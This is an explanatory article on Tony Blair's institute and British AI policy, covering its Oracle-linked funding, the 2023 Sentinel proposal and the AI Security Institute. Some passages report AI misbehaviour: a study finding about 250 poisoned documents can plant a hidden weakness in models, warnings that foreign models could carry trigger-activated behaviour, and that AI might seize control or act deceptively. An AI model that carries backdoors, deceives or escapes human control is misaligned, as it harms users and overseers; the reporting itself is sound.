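# Tony Blair and the Tony Blair Institute on AI, the British State and UK Leadership in AI

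## Who is Tony Blair in the AI debate, and who funds and listens to his institute?

Sir Tony Blair was prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007 and won three general elections as leader of the Labour Party. He now runs the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a think tank and consultancy he founded in 2016. Since 2023 he and his staff have argued that the British state should make artificial intelligence its organising priority, with ministers redesigning public services around it and building the data systems it needs. Blair came to technology late and had no mobile phone until he left office. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* says his later enthusiasm for technology bemused even Alastair Campbell, his former communications director.

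TBI is a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. Blair is its only member, so he controls it as an owner would, but he takes no salary. TBI writes policy papers, as other think tanks do, and also places advisers inside governments. Some of those governments pay for the advice, and donors pay for much of the rest. Most of the dispute about TBI arises because the same organisation advises ministers on AI, helps them carry out that advice, and takes money from people with a stake in the result.

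### The strategic state

Blair's AI campaign began in February 2023 with *A New National Purpose*, a report he published with William Hague, who led the Conservative Party from 1997 to 2001 and lost the 2001 election to him. They named AI, biotechnology and climate technology as fields that would decide which countries prosper. They argued that Britain would keep declining against the United States and China unless it rebuilt its government as a "strategic state" organised around science and technology.

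They laid much of the blame on the Treasury, the finance ministry, whose control over spending they called "policy-making by accountant". According to Computer Weekly, they wanted a new unit, modelled on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to span the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office and take over the direction of science and technology. Expert judgement would replace the Treasury's value-for-money tests in guiding investment. Outside specialists would become "executive ministers" and run programmes directly, as the head of the Vaccine Taskforce had done during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also asked for health data platforms that can exchange records, and for a single digital identity for every resident.

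The pairing drew attention because Blair and Hague had spent four years attacking each other across the House of Commons. They differed even more on identity, since Hague had sat in the coalition cabinet that scrapped Blair's identity cards in 2010. A joint proposal was harder for either party to dismiss as the other side's, and the two published another joint report, on AI alone, in June 2023.

The Vaccine Taskforce is an imperfect model because it had an emergency behind it and one goal that anybody could measure. Most public investment in technology has neither. Value-for-money tests are slow, but they also restrain enthusiasts. If ministers relax them and rely on expert judgement, it matters much more who the experts are and who pays them.

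### The money

TBI publishes yearly summaries of its accounts, in dollars, that name no donors. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024) reports turnover of $145.3 million, up 20 per cent in a year, while operating expenses rose by 60 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports* (2025) reports turnover of $161.3 million for 2024 and a small deficit. The average number of staff rose from 514 in 2022 to 719 in 2023 and 786 in 2024. Some descriptions of TBI now say it has about 1,000 staff, which is higher than any average it has published.

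The best-known donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of the American database and cloud computing company Oracle. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that Ellison's foundation gave TBI more than £52 million in 2023 and pledged a further £163 million. *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, a September 2025 investigation by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin for the newsrooms Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports, gives the fullest later count. It puts the total given or pledged since 2021 at £257 million or more. Agência Pública, the Brazilian newsroom that led the coalition supporting the investigation, divided the sum into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and $218 million pledged since.

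These figures are consistent. At the exchange rates of the time, $218 million is close to the Guardian's £163 million, and the two dollar amounts add up to about £257 million. The larger total therefore seems mostly to add the gifts of 2021 and 2022 to what the Guardian had already reported, rather than reflect new donations. More than 60 per cent of the larger total was pledged after 2023, and the published figures do not show how much of that the institute has since received.

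Ellison's £52 million gift for 2023 was worth roughly $65 million at that year's exchange rates, or about 45 per cent of TBI's turnover for the year, if TBI booked the whole gift as income in 2023. This estimate combines two separately reported numbers and could be off by a fair margin. Still, it fits poorly with TBI's description of Ellison as one major funder among many. TBI does have other funders. It has confirmed donations from Saudi Arabia and the US State Department, and the Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025) records a grant of $350,000 to strengthen Ethiopia's national AI institute over 25 months. Ellison's gift for 2023 alone was almost 200 times as large as that grant.

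TBI had far more money than its British rivals. Geoghegan and colleagues compared its 2023 turnover with incomes of £4.3 million at Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of London's best-known think tanks. They also found that the pay of TBI's top earner rose from $400,000 in 2018 to $1.26 million in 2023.

### Who listens

Labour returned to power under Keir Starmer in July 2024, and five days later Blair told TBI's annual conference that AI was the "game-changer" the new government needed. Official documents that Geoghegan and colleagues obtained under freedom of information law record much of what followed. In a private meeting, Blair told Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth". He encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company in Oxford that Ellison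 funds. He also stressed the importance of a national data library, a plan to make government data available for research and AI. In May 2025 Kyle sent officials TBI's early work on the library and told them to work with TBI.

TBI staff also worked inside government. Tom Westgarth joined the small government team writing the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy, while TBI paid his salary. Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy, joined a working group on data and technology for the National Health Service (NHS) ten-year plan. In May 2024, TBI had proposed that the NHS open a "single front door" to its data for researchers and host the data outside the health service, under government control. The finished plan contained both ideas. This is good evidence of access and fairly good evidence of influence, though ministers heard from many people and the idea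 of a single gateway to health data was not TBI's alone.

The lobbying registrar looked into one of these contacts, a January 2025 meeting with the investment minister. British law requires firms to register if they approach ministers or the most senior officials on behalf of a paying client. When the registrar asked about the meeting in October 2025, TBI replied that it was a not-for-profit and did no paid lobbying. The registrar answered that the law makes no exception for not-for-profits, and asked whether anyone at the meeting was a paying client. TBI said no. In December the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2025) cleared TBI of unregistered lobbying over the meeting. The finding rests on TBI's own assurances, and it is narrow because a think tank that presses its own views on a minister does not have to register, whoever its donors are.

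TBI's access to government continued after Kyle's time. On 25 February 2026 James Murray, the Treasury minister in charge of public spending, chaired the first meeting of a panel on the use of AI across the public sector. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, names TBI, IBM and the London firm Faculty AI as members, and reports that Laura Gilbert, TBI's senior director of AI, is understood to have attended. The panel is meant to test whether departments share what they learn from pilot projects, examine individual programmes, and advise on the government's overall approach before the next spending review. TBI was thus advising the Treasury on technology policy three years after Blair and Hague had wanted to take that policy away from it.

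Blair then publicly criticised the government he was advising. In *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future*, a 5,700-word essay dated 26 May 2026, when Labour was arguing over whether to replace Starmer, Blair (2026) accused the party of having no coherent plan for a changing world. He wrote that Britain was unprepared for both the rise of China and other powers and the technology revolution led by AI. He saw no point in debating whether the technology revolution was good or bad, because it was "the thing". Kenyon (2026), in *Tony Blair’s encyclical for Keir Starmer*, picked out the demands that made headlines, including deep cuts to welfare spending and an end to the ban on new oil and gas licences.

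The passage on Europe better shows how much AI now shapes his politics. Blair opposed Brexit as strongly as anyone in British public life, yet he wrote that Britain could not fully rejoin the EU if the EU kept putting the dangers of technology ahead of its opportunities.

Andy Burnham, then preparing to run for the Labour leadership, replied within a day or so. He criticised the essay for not mentioning inequality, according to The Independent's *Andy Burnham accuses Tony Blair of failing to understand modern politics* (2026). In Newswav's *Life for Britons is much harder than it used to be*, a syndicated news story, he also says he read the essay three times and agrees on the need for higher growth. Blair addressed inequality that weekend in a newspaper article, *The Future Demands a Radical Response Based on Understanding the World* (2026). He accepted that AI could make society fairer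 or become "a new source of inequality", depending on who benefits. He proposed higher productivity, better public services and retraining, but this leaves open what happens if the gains go mainly to the owners of the technology.

Burnham became prime minister that summer, and the quarrel did TBI little harm. *The Blairite truths, still eternal* (Rentoul, 2026) reports that Blair said "I wish Andy well" at a party in July. TBI planned 21 events for Labour's conference in September, with 14 ministers speaking, and its senior director of policy, Ryan Wain, celebrated having more serving cabinet ministers than ever before.

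In *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) used internal documents to reveal that TBI sells membership of a "Global Network for Change" from $25,000 a year. Members include Microsoft, Amazon, Uber and BP, and the benefits include networking at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". At TBI events, the president of ServiceNow, a software company with defence contracts, introduced a conversation with the defence secretary, and Uber's UK policy director discussed self-driving cars on a panel with the roads minister. TBI marked such events as "supported" by the companies without mentioning that they were members of the network.

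Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said this "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". TBI answered that it had broken no rules, does not lobby for members, and takes sponsorship to cover costs as other organisations do. A few days later Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, quoted an unnamed source who said at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. TBI refused to answer further questions and accused the reporters of a partisan agenda. Until written evidence supports it, the £500,000 figure deserves less weight than the $25,000 fee, which comes from documents.

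### The conflict-of-interest charge

The charge against TBI starts from facts that are not in serious dispute. Ellison's foundation is a very large donor. His company, Oracle, sells the databases and cloud services that governments use to store and process their records, and it has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to the procurement analysts Tussell. TBI urges governments to join up their records, move them to modern systems and run AI on them. In one paper it recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that all three are Oracle customers.

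In August 2024 TBI came closer to choosing a supplier. It said there were "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system that Oracle runs, and called using a rival system from the American company Palantir "a controversial option". In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison on stage in Dubai. Ellison said that a country's first step should be to unify its data for AI, and complained that NHS data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published its paper on the national data library, which also described Britain's data systems as "fragmented".

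The rest of the charge, that TBI recommends these things because of who funds it, is an inference. The timing in Dubai is weak evidence for it, because an institute rarely writes a long policy paper in a fortnight, and Blair and Hague had called for joined-up health data two years before. That earlier call doesn't rule out funder influence either, since Ellison's gifts began in 2021. Blair has, however, wanted a national identity system since his years in office.

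The staff testimony is stronger. Geoghegan and colleagues interviewed 29 current and former employees, most anonymously. They described joint retreats and regular calls with Oracle, whose staff booked meetings to "scope out opportunities". One former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. Two employees recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who gave his name, said senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about power supply and cybersecurity in African projects. Awo Ablo, a TBI executive, also came to sit on the boards of both organisations, a link that does not depend on staff recollections.

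Unhappy former employees are not a random sample, and some of the evidence points the other way. Rwanda, where TBI had worked for years, issued a public tender in 2021 to replace Oracle systems it found too expensive, so TBI's presence did not lock it into Oracle. The figures only partly support the claim that Ellison's money turned TBI towards technology. The share of client countries receiving technology-related support rose from one in five in 2020 to more than four in five in 2022, but TBI gave a figure of 62 per cent for 2023. In Britain, the new NHS data service will sit with Wellcome, a medical research charity. The investigation reports no British contract that Oracle won through TBI's advice, and states that it does not suggest anything illegal.

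TBI rejects the charge. A spokesperson told the reporters that TBI and Oracle are separate entities, that TBI "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests", and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, has said there is "no conflict of interest" because donations are ringfenced, meaning that TBI may spend them only on set purposes. Ringfencing can stop a donor from paying for a particular conclusion, but it does much less to address the broader worry that an institute with a payroll this size has reason to avoid conclusions its largest donor would dislike.

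The charge is weaker on copyright. In April 2025 TBI published *Rebooting Copyright*, which supported letting developers train AI models on published work unless the owner opts out, then the government's preferred option. On the main point, TBI sided with the technology industry against many writers, musicians and publishers, who wanted developers to have to ask permission and pay. But Oracle's interest here is indirect. It rents computing power to companies that train models, so it would gain only if easier training brought it more business. Ellison's donations are therefore a poor explanation for the paper, and a general sympathy with the industry is a better one. That sympathy has a financial side too, because the corporate network includes Microsoft and Amazon, which both compete with Oracle in cloud computing.

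Blair wrote that he believes in an AI revolution "not because my Institute has been bought off by tech bros" but because he has studied what is happening. Several of the former staff who criticise TBI still admire him, and there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. But a donor who already agrees with Blair has no need to change his mind, and can pay for several hundred more people to make the same case. A minister who hears it from all of them may think the view is more widely shared than it is.

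## What did Blair and Hague propose for British AI, and what was adopted?

Blair and Hague (2023) argued that leading on AI should be the government's core priority for decades, and asked for money on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway then under construction. Their report, the second titled *A New National Purpose*, was subtitled *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* and came out on 13 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

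Blair and Hague complained that the state had not anticipated the rise of AI. Official advisers had overlooked large language models, and the transformer design behind them, until ChatGPT was in the news. Most people who understood the technology worked for a few companies. Blair and Hague therefore wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, and listen more to the leading firms. But they warned that competition pushes those firms to put safety second, and that one of them could grow more powerful than the state. To address this, they proposed giving the state its own first-rate researchers.

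### A million times more computing power

Blair and Hague urged speed partly because they expected rapid growth in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. They took the compute behind leading models to be doubling about every six months. That is 20 doublings in a decade, so they wrote that models in ten years would have a million times more compute.

They conceded that this pace was unlikely to hold in full, and another of their figures shows why. If the cost of computing halves every two years, as Moore's Law would suggest, five halvings in a decade would make a given model 32 times cheaper to train. Million-fold growth would then still require spending to rise about 31,000-fold. The cost of training a single model would rise from $100 million to more than $3 trillion, unless chips improved much faster than Moore's Law.

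Their historical comparison also points to a lower number. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, used about 200 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so compute doubled about every nine months between the two. Ten years at that rate gives roughly a 7,000-fold increase. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so this doesn't refute the million-fold figure. But even 7,000-fold growth supports their policy point that any fixed stock of hardware a government buys will soon look small.

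### Sentinel

Blair and Hague proposed a new national laboratory, with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its researchers would develop ways to look inside advanced models and contain them, while working out rules for them. They would also keep Britain and its partners informed about the frontier of AI. Companies were focusing on language models they could sell, so the laboratory would pursue neglected kinds of AI that might be easier to interpret and control. Blair and Hague wanted it to understand the frontier, and to push it further only if safety improved too.

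The report's unifying idea is that "regulation is research; research is regulation". AI developers have no theory comparable to the physics that an aviation regulator uses to test a wing, and they keep discovering abilities in models they have already built. Regulators therefore have to run experiments before they write rules. Some of the tests must also stay secret, because a model trained on them could learn to pass without being safe. This is the best argument in the report, and it has aged well. But a regulator that needs the companies' models, staff and goodwill may hesitate to punish them. Blair and Hague proposed year-long staff exchanges between government and industry, with a code of conduct to limit regulatory capture, but asked that the code not be onerous.

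Blair and Hague compared Sentinel to two international bodies. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states use nuclear material peacefully. Britain would start Sentinel by itself, invite allies to join, and within five years turn it into the "brain" of an international AI regulator. Companies would at first open their models to Sentinel voluntarily, but might later have to pass its tests before supplying their most capable models to member governments.

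It would be hard to turn a research body like CERN into an inspectorate. Scientists go to CERN because they want to use it, while nuclear inspectors can enter sites because states have signed agreements to admit them. Blair and Hague did not explain why the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would sign such an agreement for AI.

In mid-2023, Blair and Hague wrote that Sentinel could assess whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". This was their most far-reaching proposal, but they gave it only one sentence. They did not say who would impose the slowdown, what evidence would trigger it, or what would happen if a country refused.

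Blair and Hague also set four conditions, which they called red lines, and predicted that Sentinel would probably fail if ministers crossed them:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge, with freedom to make deals with companies quickly;
- the same freedom of action as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state research funder that operates outside many of the usual rules, and the ability to hire top technical talent;
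- a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a frontier company's laboratory;
- tight information security, to stop dangerous models from leaking or escaping control.

Blair and Hague used DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, as a guide to the funding needed. It had a budget of about £1 billion a year. They argued that it was better to build nothing than something too small to matter globally. Their own evidence doesn't support so high a bar, because they also cited Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, to show that public laboratories can do first-rate research. Mila ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers on what they called a relatively small budget.

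### From the taskforce to AISI

Blair and Hague proposed a laboratory called Sentinel. Britain never built one by that name, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of what they described. The dates make it difficult to credit them for this.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had announced AISI's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in March 2023. On 24 April, in the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it announced the taskforce's first funding and said the taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Seven weeks later Blair and Hague praised the taskforce and recommended that its head report directly to the prime minister, a small change to the existing arrangement.

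On 18 June, five days after Blair and Hague's report, ministers appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government said safety research would be central to the taskforce's work over the next few months, and that AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. In April ministers had talked more about using AI across the economy, so the emphasis moved in Sentinel's direction. But the government probably began recruiting a chair and seeking those promises before the report came out, since it is unlikely to have done both in five days.

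A shared circle of advisers better explains the resemblance. Marc Warner, the head of Faculty AI, welcomed the taskforce in the April press release. Blair and Hague thanked him in June, alongside three people from DeepMind and several academics. The report may have mattered by giving AI safety research cross-party backing a year before the government changed hands, though nobody can measure that effect.

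An early response from the AI safety community praised the breadth of the proposals, and Sentinel in particular, while disagreeing with parts of the report. One response is weak evidence of wider opinion, and this approval was not wholly independent, because Blair and Hague had taken some of their ideas on controlling compute from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, and thanked one of its researchers.

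The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later in 2023. When the Labour government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the institute closer to Sentinel, which Blair and Hague had designed around the most capable models.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and was testing leading models before release. Its budget was about one-fifteenth of the DeepMind figure. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised a further £120 million in October, without stating how many years it would cover. Even if the institute spent all of that in one year, its total budget for the year would be less than a fifth of £1 billion.

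AISI also fails to meet other red lines in the 2023 report, and by the report's logic it should have become irrelevant. It is a directorate of the technology department, without ARIA's separate legal standing, and Hogarth came from investing rather than running a laboratory.

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, of how much malicious text an attacker must add to a model's training data to create a hidden weakness. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, contrary to the common assumption that bigger models would need proportionally more. In other work, AISI found that two recent models anyone can download matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months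 it had measured through most of 2025. Testing other people's models costs far less than building your own, which is probably why AISI could do useful work with a fraction of the money.

The AI Security Institute lacks authority. Companies give it access by agreement, and ministers have not created the AI regulator that Blair and Hague wanted alongside Sentinel in the medium term. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

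AISI most closely matches the 2023 design in its role as a source of warnings. Its directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) summarises the findings. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had dropped below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

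Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control. This is very nearly the advisory role Blair and Hague had in mind, including the prime minister acting on the advice. However, agreement on a principle falls well short of a coordinated slowdown.

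### Chips and supercomputers

Blair and Hague made their most specific demands on hardware. Britain had 1.3 per cent of the combined power of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. The government planned an AI Research Resource, a pool of public computing power for researchers, with 3,000 AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. It also planned to have an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. Blair and Hague wanted 30,000 accelerators, and exascale capacity within a year, which the state would rent if necessary.

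Blair and Hague based the larger number on their estimate that 3,000 accelerators was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model. Their target, though described as radical, would therefore have given the whole pool only enough accelerators to match one company's training run.

Blair and Hague attached conditions to this computing power. Researchers who wanted more of it would face more outside scrutiny and have to show that they would use it responsibly. Cloud companies would check the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Developers would report any training run at least as large as GPT-4's. No British law yet requires those customer checks or reports.

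The AI chips arrived before the exascale machine. Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million, opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The chip count is nearly twice the government's original figure but less than a fifth of Blair and Hague's. Newer chips are faster, so the machine can do more than the count suggests. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs it, says in eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer* that it could train ChatGPT in Britain. If he is right, the state in 2025 could do roughly what OpenAI had done in 2022, a lag of three years compared with the four that Blair and Hague had complained about.

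Blair and Hague were right about demand for computing power. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and every call for applications was oversubscribed. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, make up the AI Research Resource. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists a £36 million upgrade for Dawn. Ministers now aim for 100,000 AI chips by 2030.

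The exascale computer fared much worse. The Conservatives chose Edinburgh to host it, but Labour cancelled the £800 million project in August 2024, a month after Blair's "game-changer" speech. IT Pro's *Inside Isambard-AI* puts the total cut at £1.3 billion, including money to expand the AI Research Resource. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* reports that ministers reversed the decision ten months later. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* also mentions an extra £1 billion to increase Britain's AI computing power twentyfold.

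Builders started work in June 2026. *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, gives autumn 2027 as the completion date for the site. The machine will arrive at least a year later than under the plan Blair and Hague called too slow, and more than three years after the date they wanted.

TBI's access to Labour ministers did not save the Edinburgh project in the summer of 2024, which suggests that access did not turn directly into policy. The twentyfold increase is more likely to reflect TBI's influence, because it comes from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which TBI's Tom Westgarth had helped to write.

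### Bans, treaties and whose rules to follow

Blair and Hague listed six kinds of risk from AI, beginning with technical faults such as biased hiring software and ending with existential risk. They wrote one sentence on existential risk, warning that AI systems smarter than humans might seize "ultimate control" to pursue their aims if those aims did not match ours. They gave no probability or timescale.

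Blair and Hague wanted Britain to use its permanent seat on the UN Security Council to push for a treaty or framework limited to the most urgent dangers, including autonomous weapons and the use of AI in laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. Governments would discuss which capabilities to ban outright, with candidates including AI that copies itself without human help, strategic deception, and the use of AI to make biological weapons. They also wanted all nuclear powers to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They wanted China in the talks, arguing that no government wants an AI it can't control.

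The boldest ban Blair and Hague considered was on highly capable agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own towards a goal rather than help a person do so. They thought it "may ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop. Governments have instead chosen to use it. The Treasury's October 2026 package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use agentic AI to defend British networks. A ban would have been hard to enforce anyway, since a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and letting it keep working.

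Blair and Hague wanted Britain's ordinary AI regulation to diverge from the European Union's and stay broadly in line with American standards for the time being. They expected the EU's draft AI Act to deter investment. British companies could still volunteer for tests against EU rules in order to export. Blair and Hague proposed relatively light regulation to attract start-ups, enforced by an unusually expert regulator tied to Sentinel. Britain has so far adopted the light regulation without the regulator. This is worse than the proposal, because the regulator's expertise would have made the light rules safe.

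### Universities, talent and British companies

Blair and Hague wrote that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, backed by more than a dozen universities, had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They proposed winding down its AI work, giving the money to Sentinel, and having the institute concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects and systems. The angriest response came from the institute. Its director, Sir Adrian Smith, told Times Higher Education that the comments were "ill-informed" and that TBI had not consulted widely. He also asked the government for significant investment in AI research.

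Smith had an institute to defend, but his complaint about consultation was reasonable. Blair and Hague thanked academics at Oxford and Cambridge and listed nobody as coming from the Turing. They had the stronger argument on substance. They noted that the Turing's latest AI strategy made little or no mention of large language models. An analysis cited by Times Higher Education found that DeepMind produced the vast majority of the leading AI papers by British-based researchers in 2020. But that is a failing of British universities in general, which closing one institute's AI programme would not have fixed.

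Ministers kept the Alan Turing Institute open and built AISI alongside it. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Turing to put defence and national security first. This narrowed its role but did not follow the 2023 plan. The Turing still does AI research, including work with AISI on malicious training data.

To find more researchers, Blair and Hague proposed international recruitment and two-year "polymath fellowships", which would pay scientists to learn AI and AI specialists to learn another science. In February 2025 they published a joint report on science that called for a visa for AI talent.

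They also worried that British AI depended too heavily on one American-owned company, DeepMind. The Sovereign AI Fund, which ministers launched in 2026, tackles that dependence by investing in British firms. The Treasury added £60 million to it in October. In November the fund backed Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London, as the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced. The investment fits Blair and Hague's 2023 call for a fresh look at whether the state should subsidise chipmaking.

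The fund also provides computing time. Prima Mente, a company developing a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, received a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about 2 per cent of the machine's annual capacity. In 2023 Blair and Hague had looked mainly to public laboratories and computers for sovereignty, so that the state could judge AI without relying on the companies that sell it. A stake in a private chip firm may make Britain richer and less dependent on imports, but it does not give ministers independent advice.

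## How has the institute's position on AI risk and sovereignty changed since 2023?

TBI still holds its 2023 view that AI should be a government's first priority, but it has changed its position on what Britain should own and how much the country should fear AI. In 2023 Blair and Hague wanted a state laboratory at the frontier of AI and were willing to discuss banning some kinds of AI. By 2026 TBI was advising most countries to get the most capable models from abroad, and it treated public hostility to AI as a danger in itself.

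### A law for frontier models

In September 2024 the new Labour government was drafting an AI bill. Press reports said it would turn AI companies' existing safety promises into legal duties and move AISI out of the technology department. TBI gathered academics, campaigners and company staff to advise on the bill, and published the result as *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

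The institute wanted the bill to bind only rich developers of highly capable general-purpose models, who would have to manage the risks of their models and report on them. The starting point was a set of pledges that 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul. The companies had promised to assess the dangers of each model throughout its life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one.

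The paper advised against copying the pledges straight into an act of Parliament. It proposed that ministers and expert bodies write the technical rules later, including which models to cover. EU law set the threshold at 10^25 calculations in training, an American executive order at 10^26, and a Californian bill at $100 million in training costs. All of these thresholds go out of date as training gets cheaper, because a dangerous model can then fall below them. The paper suggested combining several measures and updating them.

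The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) wanted AISI to be independent of ministers but to have no power to punish anyone. AISI would develop tests, promote common standards abroad, help outside assessors judge whether companies' safety practices were good enough, and report publicly on who was complying. TBI feared that companies would stop cooperating with AISI if it became a regulator. TBI wanted AISI's independence set in law because an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, never got the independence it was supposed to have and became less effective as a result.

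In 2023, Blair and Hague wanted their laboratory to grow into the "brain" of an international regulator. The 2024 design instead leaves fines to existing regulators, to ministers for now, and perhaps to a new regulator later, which reduces the risk of regulatory capture.

The paper recommended keeping Britain's sector-by-sector approach for everything except frontier AI, with the medicines regulator, for example, overseeing AI in medicine. Its reasoning was that the harm a system does depends heavily on where people use it, and that existing regulators know their own fields. It acknowledged that the approach had gaps, since educational technology had no regulator and the government had set aside £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to 2030. It supported a separate law only for dangers that cut across every sector, such as help with cyberattacks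 or biological weapons.

The paper expresses doubts about its own proposal, a bill on the duties of model developers. It describes the risks from current models as limited, doubts that fines would change companies' behaviour much, and notes that Britain could not block a model worldwide on its own. At one point it gives the lack of similar American rules as a reason to regulate the use of AI and leave models alone "at this stage", which is hard to reconcile with the bill. Joint drafting probably explains these doubts and the inconsistency. The contributors included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, as well as researchers who worry about extreme risks, and an editor's note says that co-authors did not agree on every point.

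The advice on AISI had little effect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but says that its access, which still depends on companies' goodwill, has been under threat.

Meanwhile, governments were generally shifting their focus from AI's risks to its opportunities, according to Lawfare, as seen at the 2025 Paris AI summit and then in the G7's statements. TBI made a similar shift at about the same time. In January 2025, *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way* (Blair and Hague, 2025) introduced AI with the examples of office software, faster cancer scans and facial recognition for the police.

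### Sovereignty as choice

In mid-2025 TBI was still warning against relying on other countries for AI resources. Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) reports its call to reform planning, infrastructure and energy so that Britain could avoid this. But TBI had already given up on a British frontier model. MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* summarises its advice to leave training frontier models to the United States, China and the Gulf states and to lead in using AI.

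The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) turned this advice into a general theory. In the foreword, Blair called the urge to build everything at home understandable but wrong. He defined sovereignty as the ability to act "with agency and choice" while depending on others. TBI's figures suggest that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for almost every country. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15 per cent, and only 32 countries have AI data centres. Even the United States depends on Taiwan, which makes almost all of the advanced chips.

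TBI suggests that governments look separately at each layer of AI, from energy and chips up to finished applications, and pick one of three postures for it:

- **Control** means owning a system or having legal command over it, because losing it would be too dangerous. Japan's FugakuNEXT supercomputer is one of TBI's examples.
- **Steer** means shaping a system that others own, through regulation, purchasing and technical standards.
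- **Depend** means relying on a foreign supplier. TBI approves of this where a government bargains for something in return, such as joint development, and warns against it where the government can neither inspect nor change what it buys.

The scheme can also be applied to Britain, which is not among TBI's six case studies. Isambard-AI is an example of control, AISI's work on testing standards is an attempt to steer, and a department that relies on an American chatbot is an example of dependence.

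If sovereignty is defined as choice, almost any arrangement a government chose qualifies. A better test is whether the government could later leave the arrangement. TBI partly accepts this. It wants countries to keep some computing capacity of their own for health care and national security, in case a supplier cuts them off, and to buy systems that work with competitors' products. It also warns that a foreign model could contain hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, or could write less secure code for a rival country. But it leaves each government to work out how much of this expensive capacity it needs. Access to foreign technology can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates gets advanced American computing power by accepting American export controls and limits on its work with China.

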